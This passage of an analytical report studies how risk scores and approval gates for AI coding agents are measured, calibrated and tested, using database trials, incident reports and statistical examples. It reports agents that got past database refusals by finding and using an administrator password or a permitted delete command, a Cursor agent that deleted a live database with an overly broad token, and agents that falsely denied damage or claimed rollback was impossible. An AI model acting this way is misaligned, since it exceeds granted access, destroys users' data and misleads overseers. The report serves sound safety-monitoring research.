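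The `FLUSHDB` command is identical in both cases, so a scorer needs to take into account which database the session has selected. It can get this from the earlier commands or by querying the server. AgentTrust's list of seven dangerous sequences wouldn't help here, because the danger comes from a missing step. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that the layout made this mistake unusually easy.

In other trials, the harm came from a series of steps that were each easy to approve. Kaya and colleagues gave agents restricted accounts and left an administrator's password in an ordinary settings table. The password appeared in the agent's results in 106 trials, and the agent used it in 24 of them. Typically, the database refused a command, and the agent then looked through the tables, found the password, logged in as administrator and ran the command again. Reading a settings table is harmless in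 most sessions. A scorer that skips read-only actions, as Claude Code's does for file reading, would first detect the problem at the login.

An agent blocked from running one command can also do the same damage with another. When restricted agents had to free disk space on PostgreSQL, the database blocked them from emptying or dropping a table. In 6 of 36 trials, they then used a permitted command to delete rows from the same table, and they did the same in 8 of 36 trials on MySQL. Counting each blocked command as a prevented harm would be wrong for those 14 trials.

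Agent actions that are reasonable individually can cause harm together. Each index that speeds up a search also slows writes to the table, because the database has to keep the index current. Marek (2026), in *The unbearable lightness of one more index*, audited 838 indexes that coding agents had designed and found only ten that served no requirement, but together the indexes slowed the database too much. A reviewer judging them one at a time would have been right to approve nearly all of them and would still have missed the problem. To catch it, a scorer would have to track the combined effect of the indexes on each table, which none of the products described so far appears to do.

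### Anthropic's regraded sessions

Tests on disposable databases can't show how often agents do serious damage in ordinary work. Anthropic has published one comparison from real use. It re-graded Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, scoring each for severity and for whether the action had been explicitly requested. Serious harm here means a severity of 7 or more out of 10.

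Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode's rate was lower at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The preselection alone could produce a gap of this size, so the gap doesn't show that auto mode prevents about 60% of serious harm. In an invented case, each mode has 100,000 sessions and 63 of them contain serious harm, so neither mode is safer. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contain serious harm. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more that looks suspicious, the share is 2.4%. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report how many sessions of each kind there were and how many the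 pipeline flagged. The preselection could equally make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is.

A model graded the harm from session records, and Anthropic does not describe checking its grades against the affected systems. If the grader misses some of the same harms as the reviewer model in auto mode, those harms will go uncounted and auto mode will appear safer than it is. In a joint test with its Korean counterpart, Singapore AISI (2026) found gaps in how automated judges interpreted agents' behavior, and cases where an agent's claims didn't match its actions.

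Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. People who switched it on may have had better backups or tidier projects, or may have given the agent longer and riskier tasks. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so they may not represent either group well.

"Manual" is also a loose description. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad ones that auto mode ignores, such as permission to run any Python program. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve, which would make the comparison weaker evidence about human judgment than it seems.

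Anthropic gives no sample sizes. If each group had 1,000 flagged sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 3.9 percentage points would be about 2 to 6 points. With 100 sessions in each group, the interval would include zero.

The result is consistent with the study of planted commands, in which testers approved most of the dangerous ones, and auto mode quite plausibly has a real benefit. A randomized trial would be far more convincing. Anthropic could turn auto mode on by default for a random half of new accounts, then inspect a random sample of sessions from both halves. That would still only compare two ways of working. To test the reviewer's judgment, Anthropic would also have to publish how often actions the reviewer nearly blocked went on to do harm, compared with actions it passed at once.

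### What people learn only later

Unlike benchmarks, reports of incidents in real use describe real damage, but they don't include similar actions that went well. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That count can't be used to calculate how often agent actions cause harm or to test a risk score. Individual cases do show how much the apparent harm can change after an incident.

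The best-known case is the deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to April 24, 2026. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a task in the company's test environment when it hit a mismatch in its login details. According to Kaya and colleagues, it found an access token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the live database and its backups.

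The loss looked permanent at first. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that three months of reservations were gone. Two days later PocketOS had its data back because Railway restored it from its own backups. Someone who labelled the outcome on the first day would have recorded the loss of three months of business records, but by the third day the right label was an outage of about 30 hours, which is still serious but much less so.

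Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway then extended its 48-hour delay on final deletion to this command. A severity rating learned from the April incident would now be too high for the same request, at least if the customer notices the deletion within that time.

Kaya and colleagues describe two earlier cases that took a similar course. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database and told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. In February 2026, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in a record file. The file was out of date, and the agent deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal snapshot. In all three cases, recovery depended on something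 that neither the agent nor, at first, its user knew about, so no scorer could have accounted for it.

Agents' own reports are an unreliable record of the damage they cause. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, at least 149 of the 739 runs that caused damage ended without a usable description of it. In most of those runs, the agent ran out of turns before writing a report. In some others, the report missed or denied the damaging change.

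Other harm takes longer to appear. In one trial that Kaya and colleagues describe, an agent asked to free disk space changed a setting in Kafka, a program that stores streams of messages, to keep the live audit log for four days instead of seven. The edit changes a single number, but Kafka then deletes audit records sooner than the operator intended, and nobody may notice until they need one.

Harm to someone else's system is even harder to find. A company can compare its own database with yesterday's copy, but it can't look inside a customer's inbox. When an agent sends a message, payment or form to an outsider, someone has to ask the recipient what happened.

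## Turning a score into a probability when harm is rare

An operator with records of what its agents' past actions did can use them to convert a risk score into a probability of harm, and then decide which actions to block. Suppose a block takes 2 minutes of the user's time and a harmful action destroys 10 hours of work. Blocking saves time on average whenever the probability of harm is above 2 ÷ 600, or 0.33%. The operator therefore needs a score that separates actions with a 0.1% chance of harm from those with a 1% chance. The difference between 60% and 80% doesn't affect the decision, because both are far above the threshold.

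### Three measures of calibration

A *reliability curve* compares stated probabilities with what happened. The analyst sorts the actions into bins by stated probability, then plots the share of harmful actions in each bin against the bin's average stated probability. If the two match, the points lie on the diagonal. The invented example of 1,000 scored actions in the first section gives three points: 2% stated and 1% observed, 20% stated and 8% observed, and 80% stated and 60% observed. All three are below the diagonal, so the scores overstate the risk.

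*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the share of actions in each bin:

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.036

The average gap is 3.6 percentage points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that bins can hide errors, because forecasts that are too high cancel out those that are too low in the same bin.

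The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. An action rated 80% adds 0.04 if it does harm and 0.64 if it doesn't. The invented scorer's Brier score is 0.035. Lower is better, but the score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Forecasting the 5% base rate for every action would score 0.0475, so this scorer does somewhat better than that.

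That constant forecast has an ECE of zero. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a classifier can ignore its input and still be perfectly calibrated by this measure, even though it cannot tell one class from another.

### Why the average looks good when harm is rare

Suppose another scorer rates 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. It gives 9,980 actions a 0.1% chance of harm, and 8 of those do harm. It gives the other 20 a 90% chance, and only 2 of those do harm. Its high forecasts are wrong by 80 percentage points, yet its ECE is tiny:

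0.998 × 0.0002 + 0.002 × 0.80 = 0.0018

This scorer does worse than a constant forecast of the 0.1% base rate, which would get a Brier score of 0.0010 compared with the scorer's 0.0023. Neither the ECE nor the Brier score shows this on its own, because both look excellent.

*TCE* (2023) compared several calibration measures on a real dataset of web pages in which one class was very rare. Several models had a small expected calibration error (ECE), but none was well calibrated according to a measure based on statistical tests.

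Calculating calibration error (ECE) separately for harmful and harmless cases can show problems that the overall figure misses. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on sets with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE of the five ranked models (0.127) but missed 54% of harmful items. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. If only 1 item in 1,000 were harmful, its overall ECE would fall to about 0.063, making the model look even better calibrated.

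Another option is to count confident mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the share of cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. It finds that some of the most accurate safety classifiers have unreliable confidence estimates.

### Logistic and isotonic recalibration

*Recalibration* converts raw scores into better probabilities, using actions with known outcomes that the scorer did not train on. *Logistic recalibration*, or Platt scaling, assumes a smooth relationship:

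1. Convert each raw score *s* into log-odds, log(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)).
2. Find the numbers *a* and *b* for which *a* × log-odds + *b*, converted back into a probability, best fits the outcomes.
3. Apply the same *a* and *b* to new scores.

*Temperature scaling* is a simpler version that fixes *b* at zero and divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 50%.

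*Isotonic recalibration* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk:

1. Sort the actions by score and write down each outcome as 0 or 1.
2. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average, treating values already averaged together as a block.
3. Repeat until the values never fall, and give each new score the value at its position.

Isotonic regression turns outcomes of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordered by risk score, into probabilities of 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. It can fit almost any rising curve, but it overfits small samples. When harm is rare, it assigns a probability of exactly zero to every score below the lowest score of any harmful action, even if the sample has only a few actions in that range.

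In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tried both logistic and isotonic recalibration on a score for an agent's whole plan. The score uses nine features, such as the number of steps and whether any step is irreversible. Logistic recalibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013, and isotonic to 0.012. They chose the logistic version because they had only 60 plans for recalibration. The test set had 128 synthetic plans, far too few to distinguish 0.013 from 0.012, and 103 of them were designed to be unsafe.

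Recalibrating scores with an increasing function can't fix a poor ranking, because it leaves their order unchanged. *Who Drifted* (2026) found that recalibrating a cheap reviewer model corrected its consistently generous scoring but couldn't make it distinguish cases it had never told apart.

### Are reviewer models calibrated?

Most published tests of reviewer models' calibration use text rather than agent actions, and they usually find the models overconfident. All six general-purpose models in Hu's test were overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects for this by dividing a model's log-odds by a constant, called the temperature. The best temperatures in Hu's test ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and a temperature of 9 turns a confidence of 99% into 62%. Fitting one temperature per model reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of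 2.8 to 6 without changing any decision.

Some reviewers give scores so close to 0 or 1 that there is little to recalibrate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a safety classifier that reasons before it answers and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms, the classifier kept about a tenth of its recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also found that reasoning can raise a detector's accuracy but hurt its recall where false alarms have to be rare. Claude Code's second stage reasons before it decides, so it would be worth testing for the same problem.

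*RubricRefine* (2026) comes closer to agents' actions. A model scores tool-using code before it runs, and the paper compares that score with whether the code produced the correct answer. With GPT-4.1, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.115, meaning that scores differed from actual success rates by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The paper measured task success rather than damage, but the same design would work for damage.

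*ProbGuard* (2026) trains a model to forecast the risk of a chatbot's unfinished answer, using 16 sampled continuations of each answer to build the training targets. A developer could similarly run an agent's action in 16 copies of a system and count the losses. But one loss in 16 runs is already 6%, so the developer would need many more runs to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

### How many blocks are right

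In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. If *b* is the base rate of dangerous actions, then

precision = 0.83*b* ÷ (0.83*b* + 0.004(1 − *b*))

For 1 million actions, the same two error rates give very different results:

| Base rate | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
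|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

Uncertainty about the miss rate has little effect on precision here. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is 19% if the miss rate is 9%, and 15% if it is 30%. Halving the false-block rate to 0.2% would raise precision to 29%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in intrusion detection.

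A gate with low precision can still be worth keeping. With the costs in the opening example, a block is worthwhile even if it is right only 2% of the time. In auto mode, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false block. False blocks matter more if each block interrupts a person, who may start approving everything. A block counts as right here if the action matched a label for dangerous behavior, so the share of blocks that prevent actual damage is probably lower.

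### Correcting for resampled training data

A scorer trained on a set with extra harmful cases learns the wrong base rate. Meta's training data had five harmless changes for each harmful one, while only about 0.17% of real changes caused a severe incident. The correction multiplies the odds:

corrected odds = raw odds × (real odds of harm ÷ training odds of harm)

Dividing the real odds of harm (0.0017 ÷ 0.9983) by the training odds (1 ÷ 5) gives a multiplier of 0.0085. A raw output of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 0.0085, or a probability of about 0.8%. A raw output of 0.9 becomes 7%, and 0.99 becomes 46%.

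The same correction changes the meaning of the *NEXUS* score. Hossain and colleagues block a plan that breaks one critical rule if its score is at least 0.75. But about 80% of their test plans were unsafe, so a plan with a score of 0.75 is slightly safer than average. If the plans used to fit the score had the same mix, a score of 0.75 would mean a risk of about 0.07% where 1 plan in 1,000 is unsafe.

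The correction is exact only if the base rate is all that differs, as when a developer drops harmless cases at random. It can fail when a score is moved from one real setting to another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested language models that estimate whether an answer is correct. When they changed only the share of correct answers, applying the known correction improved the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173. When they moved scores between real tasks, such as from mathematics to summarizing, and estimated the new base rate from unlabeled scores, the recalibrated forecasts were worse than the raw ones in 49% of cases.

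Keeping the natural mix doesn't guarantee calibration either. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) shows that, for the type of classifier it studies, predicted probabilities become more inflated as the positive class gets rarer. Either way, the probabilities need a final check against unsampled data.

### How many actions the check needs

The 3/*n* limit for inspections that find no damage applies here too. If 3,000 independent actions do no harm, the rate of harm is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 0.1% the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 actions is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If one action does harm, it takes about 4,700 actions to establish the same limit.

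Steps in one session aren't independent. An agent that mistakes the live database for the test copy may get every later command wrong for the same reason, and the user, the instructions and the permissions are usually the same throughout. A common approximation divides the number of actions by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of actions per session and *r* is the correlation between outcomes in the same session. Suppose the 3,000 actions came from 60 sessions of 50. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 500 independent actions, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. If one early mistake decides the outcome of a whole session, there are really only 60 observations, and up to 5% of sessions could be harmful.

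When a few losses are enormous, estimating the average loss takes far more data than estimating how often harm occurs. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 loses an hour of work and 1 in 100,000 loses 1,000 hours. The expected loss is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 hours per action, and 91% of it comes from the rarer event. A sample of 3,000 actions has a 97% chance of missing that event, and the estimated average loss would then be about ten times too small. Estimating the frequency of harm with a standard error of 20% would take about 25,000 independent actions, while estimating the average loss with the same relative precision would take about 2 million.

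An operator that can't wait for 2 million actions could estimate severity from what an action could destroy, for example from the cost of rebuilding a database, and use the outcome data only to estimate the probability of harm.

### CASEL: probability times consequence

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines a calibrated probability and a separate severity estimate in one decision rule for each tool call. The system uses isotonic recalibration to estimate the probability *p* that the call is wrong. It estimates the consequence *c* of an error, on a scale from 0 to 1, by multiplying a fixed severity for the tool by a factor for scope, such as the number of records affected. It can then run the call, verify it, try it in a sandbox, request clarification from the user, request approval from a person, or decline to act.

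Reversibility determines which of these are available. Sandboxing is never available for an irreversible action, for example, and the simulation allowed human approval only for irreversible actions with a high consequence. Among the available options, the system picks the one with the lowest total cost:

cost = *g* × *p* × *c* + 0.02 × computing cost + 0.015 × cost to the user

Here *g* is the share of errors that remain after the intervention. Zhang and colleagues set it at 1 for running the call directly, 0.42 for verification, 0.15 for a sandbox and 0.04 for human approval. With their costs, three invented calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong lead to different choices:

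| Call | Consequence | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Reversible edit | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.062 | **0.048** | Unavailable |
| Irreversible payment | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | Unavailable | **0.061** |

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with no real agent or tools. Each of 20 repetitions had 40,000 actions for calibration and 6,000 test sessions of 20 actions. Of these actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. A serious failure means a wrong action with a consequence of at least 0.45. Apart from the first row, every rule below used the same amount of computing:

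| Rule | Sessions with a serious failure | Average harm per session | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Rank by probability | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability × consequence | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.5% | 0.194 | 0% |
| CASEL with a session risk budget | 11.8% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

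CASEL did much better than ranking by probability alone. Multiplying probability by consequence reduced harm just as well as CASEL, but CASEL needed about 30% fewer approvals. Ranking by consequence alone led to the fewest serious failures, even though it ignores how likely an action is to be wrong. That result is partly built into the simulation, which defines a serious failure by its consequence and gives the system a fairly good estimate of that consequence.

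Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to choosing interventions based on whether an action is reversible, because the share of sessions with a serious failure more than doubled when they allowed only verification. But that change also removed the sandbox and human approval, the two interventions with the highest assumed success rates, so it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing whether an action is reversible.

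Calibration mattered less. It reduced the expected calibration error by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%. Using raw scores instead raised the share of sessions with a serious failure by 1.2 percentage points.

The session budget made things worse. It added up *p* × *c* for the actions that ran directly and stopped letting actions run directly once the total would pass 0.08. Late in a session, it applied scrutiny to low-risk actions, which left less for dangerous ones given the same total amount of scrutiny. The running total was also unreliable, because true expected harm was above the estimate on 54% of the steps that ran directly. Other kinds of session tracking might still help, since the simulation simply adds up harm over actions and so can't include steps that are dangerous only in combination.

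### What CASEL can certify

CASEL can also set a limit on *p* × *c*, above which no action runs directly. The aim is to keep the average harm of directly executed actions below a target *e*. The operator tries a fixed list of *K* limits and accepts one only if

observed average harm + √(ln(*K* ÷ *d*) ÷ (2*n*)) ≤ *e*

where *n* is the number of calibration records that would run directly and *d* is the accepted chance of a wrong guarantee. Zhang and colleagues used 20 limits and a 10% chance of error.

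The guarantee holds only if the operator fixes the scorer and the list of limits before collecting the records. The records must be independent, come from the same mix of actions as actual use, and play no part in the recalibration. To keep the records independent, Zhang and colleagues took only one action from each of 40,000 sessions. The test must also cover the actions that the complete system runs directly, because the system's other rules could select an unusually harmful subset.

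In the simulation, true average harm never exceeded the target. But the square-root term, which acts as a safety margin, is 0.010 with about 25,000 directly executed records. When the rule took effect, the lowest target it could certify was 0.014, although the true average was 0.0035. Even if all 40,000 records had run directly without harm, the margin would have been 0.008. Certifying a target of 0.001 would take about 2.6 million harmless records.

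The margin is so wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any pattern of losses between 0 and 1, including one where half of all actions are disasters. At the same confidence, a bound designed for records with no harm would certify a risk of 0.001 from about 5,300 such records. For the harm seen in the simulation, a Chernoff bound, which is tighter when the average is small, would certify about 0.005 instead of 0.014. So the main obstacle to certifying the simulated system was the choice of formula, though no formula can certify a risk of 1 in 100,000 from 40,000 records.

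The bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues assumed the effects of the interventions. Halving every intervention's effectiveness raised the share of sessions with a serious failure from 7.0% to 21.0%. Their figure for human approval implies that a person catches 96% of errors, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. At that lower rate, asking a person to approve the invented payment would have an expected loss of 0.209, compared with 0.180 for running it unchecked, and CASEL should verify it instead. Zhang and colleagues plan to measure the effects on real benchmarks.

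### When the agent, its tools or its users change

A calibrated score can become wrong even if the scorer stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed reviewer model can stop agreeing with people when users, policies or the mix of cases change. Changes to tools can also make a score wrong. For example, the same command became less likely to cause a permanent loss after Railway added its 48-hour deletion delay.

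A new agent may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three reviewer models judge code from 35 coding agents on 250 software problems and compared the verdicts with test results. The reviewers accepted a larger share of the failed solutions from more capable agents. A follow-up with eight other agents on the same problems found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. If this is also true of dangerous actions, a reviewer's miss rate will rise as agents improve.

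Correcting an estimate with old error rates can make it worse. When Li used reviewers' error rates on one agent version to correct their verdicts on the next, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction divides by the difference between the shares of good and bad work that a reviewer accepts. If a reviewer accepts 80% of good solutions and 50% of bad ones, that difference is 0.3, so a 3-point shift in its acceptance rate becomes a 10-point error.

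Re-scoring a fixed set of old cases won't reveal this problem, because it can detect only changes in the reviewer. Watching the scores won't reveal it either, because Afrin and Shihab prove that unlabeled data can't guarantee calibration without further assumptions. Two settings can produce identical scores while 25% of cases are positive in one and 75% in the other, so any single forecast is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

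Labeled examples from the new task help a lot when both outcomes are common. Across 448 transfers between tasks, reusing a logistic recalibration fitted on another task gave a worse Brier score than the raw score in 34% of cases, while fitting a temperature to 16 examples from the new task did so in 9%. But if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 16 will contain a harmful one less than 2% of the time.

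Recalibrating therefore makes sense when something known to matter changes, such as the agent's model, the reviewer's model or instructions, the available tools, the backup arrangements or the group of users. Detecting a problem from the harm rate alone could take too long. If the rate among allowed actions doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, an operator needs to inspect roughly 10,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 100 inspections a day, that takes more than three months.

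Between such changes, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities and tracking the results with a *confidence sequence*, a set of intervals that stays valid no matter how often the operator checks the results. With ordinary 95% intervals, an operator that ran a separate check every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The operator can also inspect high-scoring actions more often, since harm should be easier to find among them, and then use the known selection probabilities to weight the results so that they represent all the actions that ran.

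## How blocking actions hides the outcomes needed to test the score

Recalibrating a score or auditing a sample of actions requires knowing the outcomes of those actions, but a gate prevents the outcomes of the actions that the scorer rates most dangerous.

Suppose a company's agents propose 100,000 actions in a month. The gate blocks 400 of them, and the company later learns that 20 of the 99,600 allowed actions did harm. The share of harmful actions that the gate caught depends on how many of the 400 would have done harm, and nobody knows that number:

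| Blocked actions that would have done harm | All harmful actions | Share caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 5% |
| 80 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 400 | 420 | 95% | 100% |

In all four cases the company has the same log, with the same scores, the same 400 blocks and the same 20 harms.

### Selective labels

Blocking an action hides the outcome needed to test its risk score, a problem known as *selective labels*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, and released defendants aren't a random sample. Medical researchers call a similar problem *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces research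 on verification bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that an error rate calculated from the labeled cases, here the allowed actions, can stay wrong however large the sample grows. An analyst can't assume that blocked actions would have turned out like allowed ones with the same features if whoever made the decision knew something that the log omits. For example, a user might refuse a branch deletion because a colleague has mentioned unfinished work on that branch. That deletion would be more dangerous than allowed deletions with the same wording and score. If a gate blocks all actions above a fixed score, there are no allowed actions in that range to compare them with.

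Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called *contraction*, which takes advantage of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar ones:

1. The model scores the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released.
2. The analyst removes the 20 with the highest scores, which leaves 70.
3. The analyst counts how many of those 70 failed to return, and compares this with the strict judge's 70.

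If 8 of the 70 people the model would have released failed to return, compared with 12 of the 70 the strict judge released, the model chose better at the same release rate. The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases, for example because the court assigns cases at random. It also assumes that the model would have detained the 10 people the lenient judge detained. A company could use the same method if it randomly assigned agent sessions to a lenient or a strict reviewer.

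Missing outcomes also make the data less useful for training the next model. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe trained a fraud model, used it to block payments, and trained a replacement a year later with the same features and method. The replacement did much worse, both in validation and in use. The first model had been removing fraud from the second model's training data. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat doesn't think that explains such a large drop. An agent scorer that learns only from actions that ran could likewise stop recognizing the dangers it used to block.

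### Warnings that prevent the predicted harm

A score can also change the outcome of an action that does run. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the patient's blood pressure from falling. When the forecasts are then compared with the outcomes, the model will seem to exaggerate the risk.

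Suppose a scorer gives each of an AI agent's 200 database changes a 10% chance of losing data, which is correct if nobody makes a fresh backup. Users see the warning and back up the database before they approve each change, so 4 changes lose data instead of the expected 20. An analyst who recalibrates the score to these results will lower it from 10% to 2%. If 2% is too low to trigger the warning, users will stop making the extra backups and the losses will return. The forecast needs to state whether it assumes a new backup, as in "10% without a new backup", and the log needs to record whether anyone made one.

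Blocking can also cause the harm that a score predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that hospitals use to deny a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. More of those patients die as a result, and a model retrained on the new data predicts even lower survival. Similarly, a gate that stops an agent halfway through a database upgrade may leave an application broken. If the company records the agent's commands as the cause of the outage, the next scorer trained on those records will rate such commands as dangerous.

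A score's accuracy after launch is a poor guide to whether it is useful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a medical model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and that getting worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients after launch can be a sign that the model is helping.

As the database trials showed, blocking a harmful action doesn't always prevent the harm. A block also changes what the agent does next. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a defense called AttriGuard blocked unauthorized actions in 13 cases, and in 12 of them the agent later completed the action that the user had authorized. AttriGuard also blocked legitimate actions in nine cases, and the authorized result never happened in any of them.

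### Meta's trial of extra review

A randomized trial avoids many of these problems because actions are chosen for extra scrutiny at random. Paraspatki and colleagues ran one at Meta on the riskiest 5% of code changes, as ranked by the Diff Risk Score. Over five weeks, they randomly assigned 7,981 changes to normal review and 7,813 to a stricter procedure. Under the stricter procedure, the software assigned an additional expert reviewer and warned developers who tried to release a change without resolving the risk. Developers could still continue if they gave a reason.

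| Measure | Relative difference under stricter review |
|---|---|
| Changes whose final version scored below the risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Comments from reviewers | +6.18% |
| Versions of each change | +4.89% |
| Time from first version to release | +0.45% |

These are relative differences. If 20% of changes had ended below the threshold under normal review, a rise of 9.56% would bring the share to about 22%.

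Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure incidents. They acknowledge that the final score is a model's output and that a lower one may not mean fewer incidents. There are several ways for the score to fall without any reduction in harm:

- An author could lower the score by rewriting the title or test plan.
- An author could split a risky change into two that each score below the threshold. The same code would still reach users.
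- Authors abandoned more changes under the stricter procedure. If those were the riskiest ones, and the share counts only released changes, it would rise even if nobody made any change safer. An author could also resubmit an abandoned change later.

Harm could also fall without any change in the score. Authors could satisfy the procedure by adding a switch that quickly turns off the new code, which would shorten an outage even if the score didn't account for the switch.

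The trial was large enough to make counting incidents worthwhile. If its changes caused severe incidents as often as the riskiest 5% did in Meta's 2023 test, there would have been about 70 under normal review. Comparing the two groups would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of roughly 40%. Detecting a smaller drop would have taken longer than five weeks. Reviewers also worked on changes from both groups, so they could have applied lessons from one to the other, making the difference look smaller.

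Paraspatki and colleagues later compared two ways of choosing the additional reviewer, on 5,372 changes. Reviewers chosen by the better method commented 9.94% more, but the share of changes that ended below the threshold did not differ significantly. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned extra scrutiny to risky changes and then counted incidents.

### Scoring silently beside an existing process

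A company can run a new scorer in *shadow mode*, recording its output while the existing process decides which actions run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after simulated tests and before a *canary* release, in which the new system controls a small part of the real work. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes this sequence for agents, where new rules first score a sample of live traffic without blocking actions and then start blocking in a limited rollout.

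Silent scoring reveals the outcome of every action the existing process allows, whatever score the new scorer gives it. That covers most actions if the existing process is a person who approves nearly everything. Silent scoring can't reveal the outcomes of actions the existing process stops, or how an agent would respond if the new scorer blocked its actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) studies the agent's response by comparing a mode that only logs violations with one that blocks them, using simulated tools.

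A silent trial is particularly useful for finding false alarms. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a program that monitors a live agent's output raised an alarm on its first day because about ten content sources shared the same star-rating field. The rule would have raised a false alarm every day. After a fix that day, the program ran for 26 days without an alarm.

Those 26 days are weak evidence that the program would catch a real problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested an automated judge on an agent that handles transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

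### Replaying blocked actions on a copy

If a gate is already in use, the company can run the blocked actions on an isolated copy of the system and see what they do. PostgresAI replayed database changes whose effects it already knew, but the same method can show what blocked actions would have done.

The copy must match the system as it was just before the action. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores that state by re-executing every earlier action in the session and checking that each result matches the original byte for byte. This works because its test environment is deterministic, so the same actions always give the same results. A live system has other users, so an exact match is often impossible. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how closely a replay reproduces the original run. A company can do this by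 replaying some allowed actions and comparing the results with the live results.

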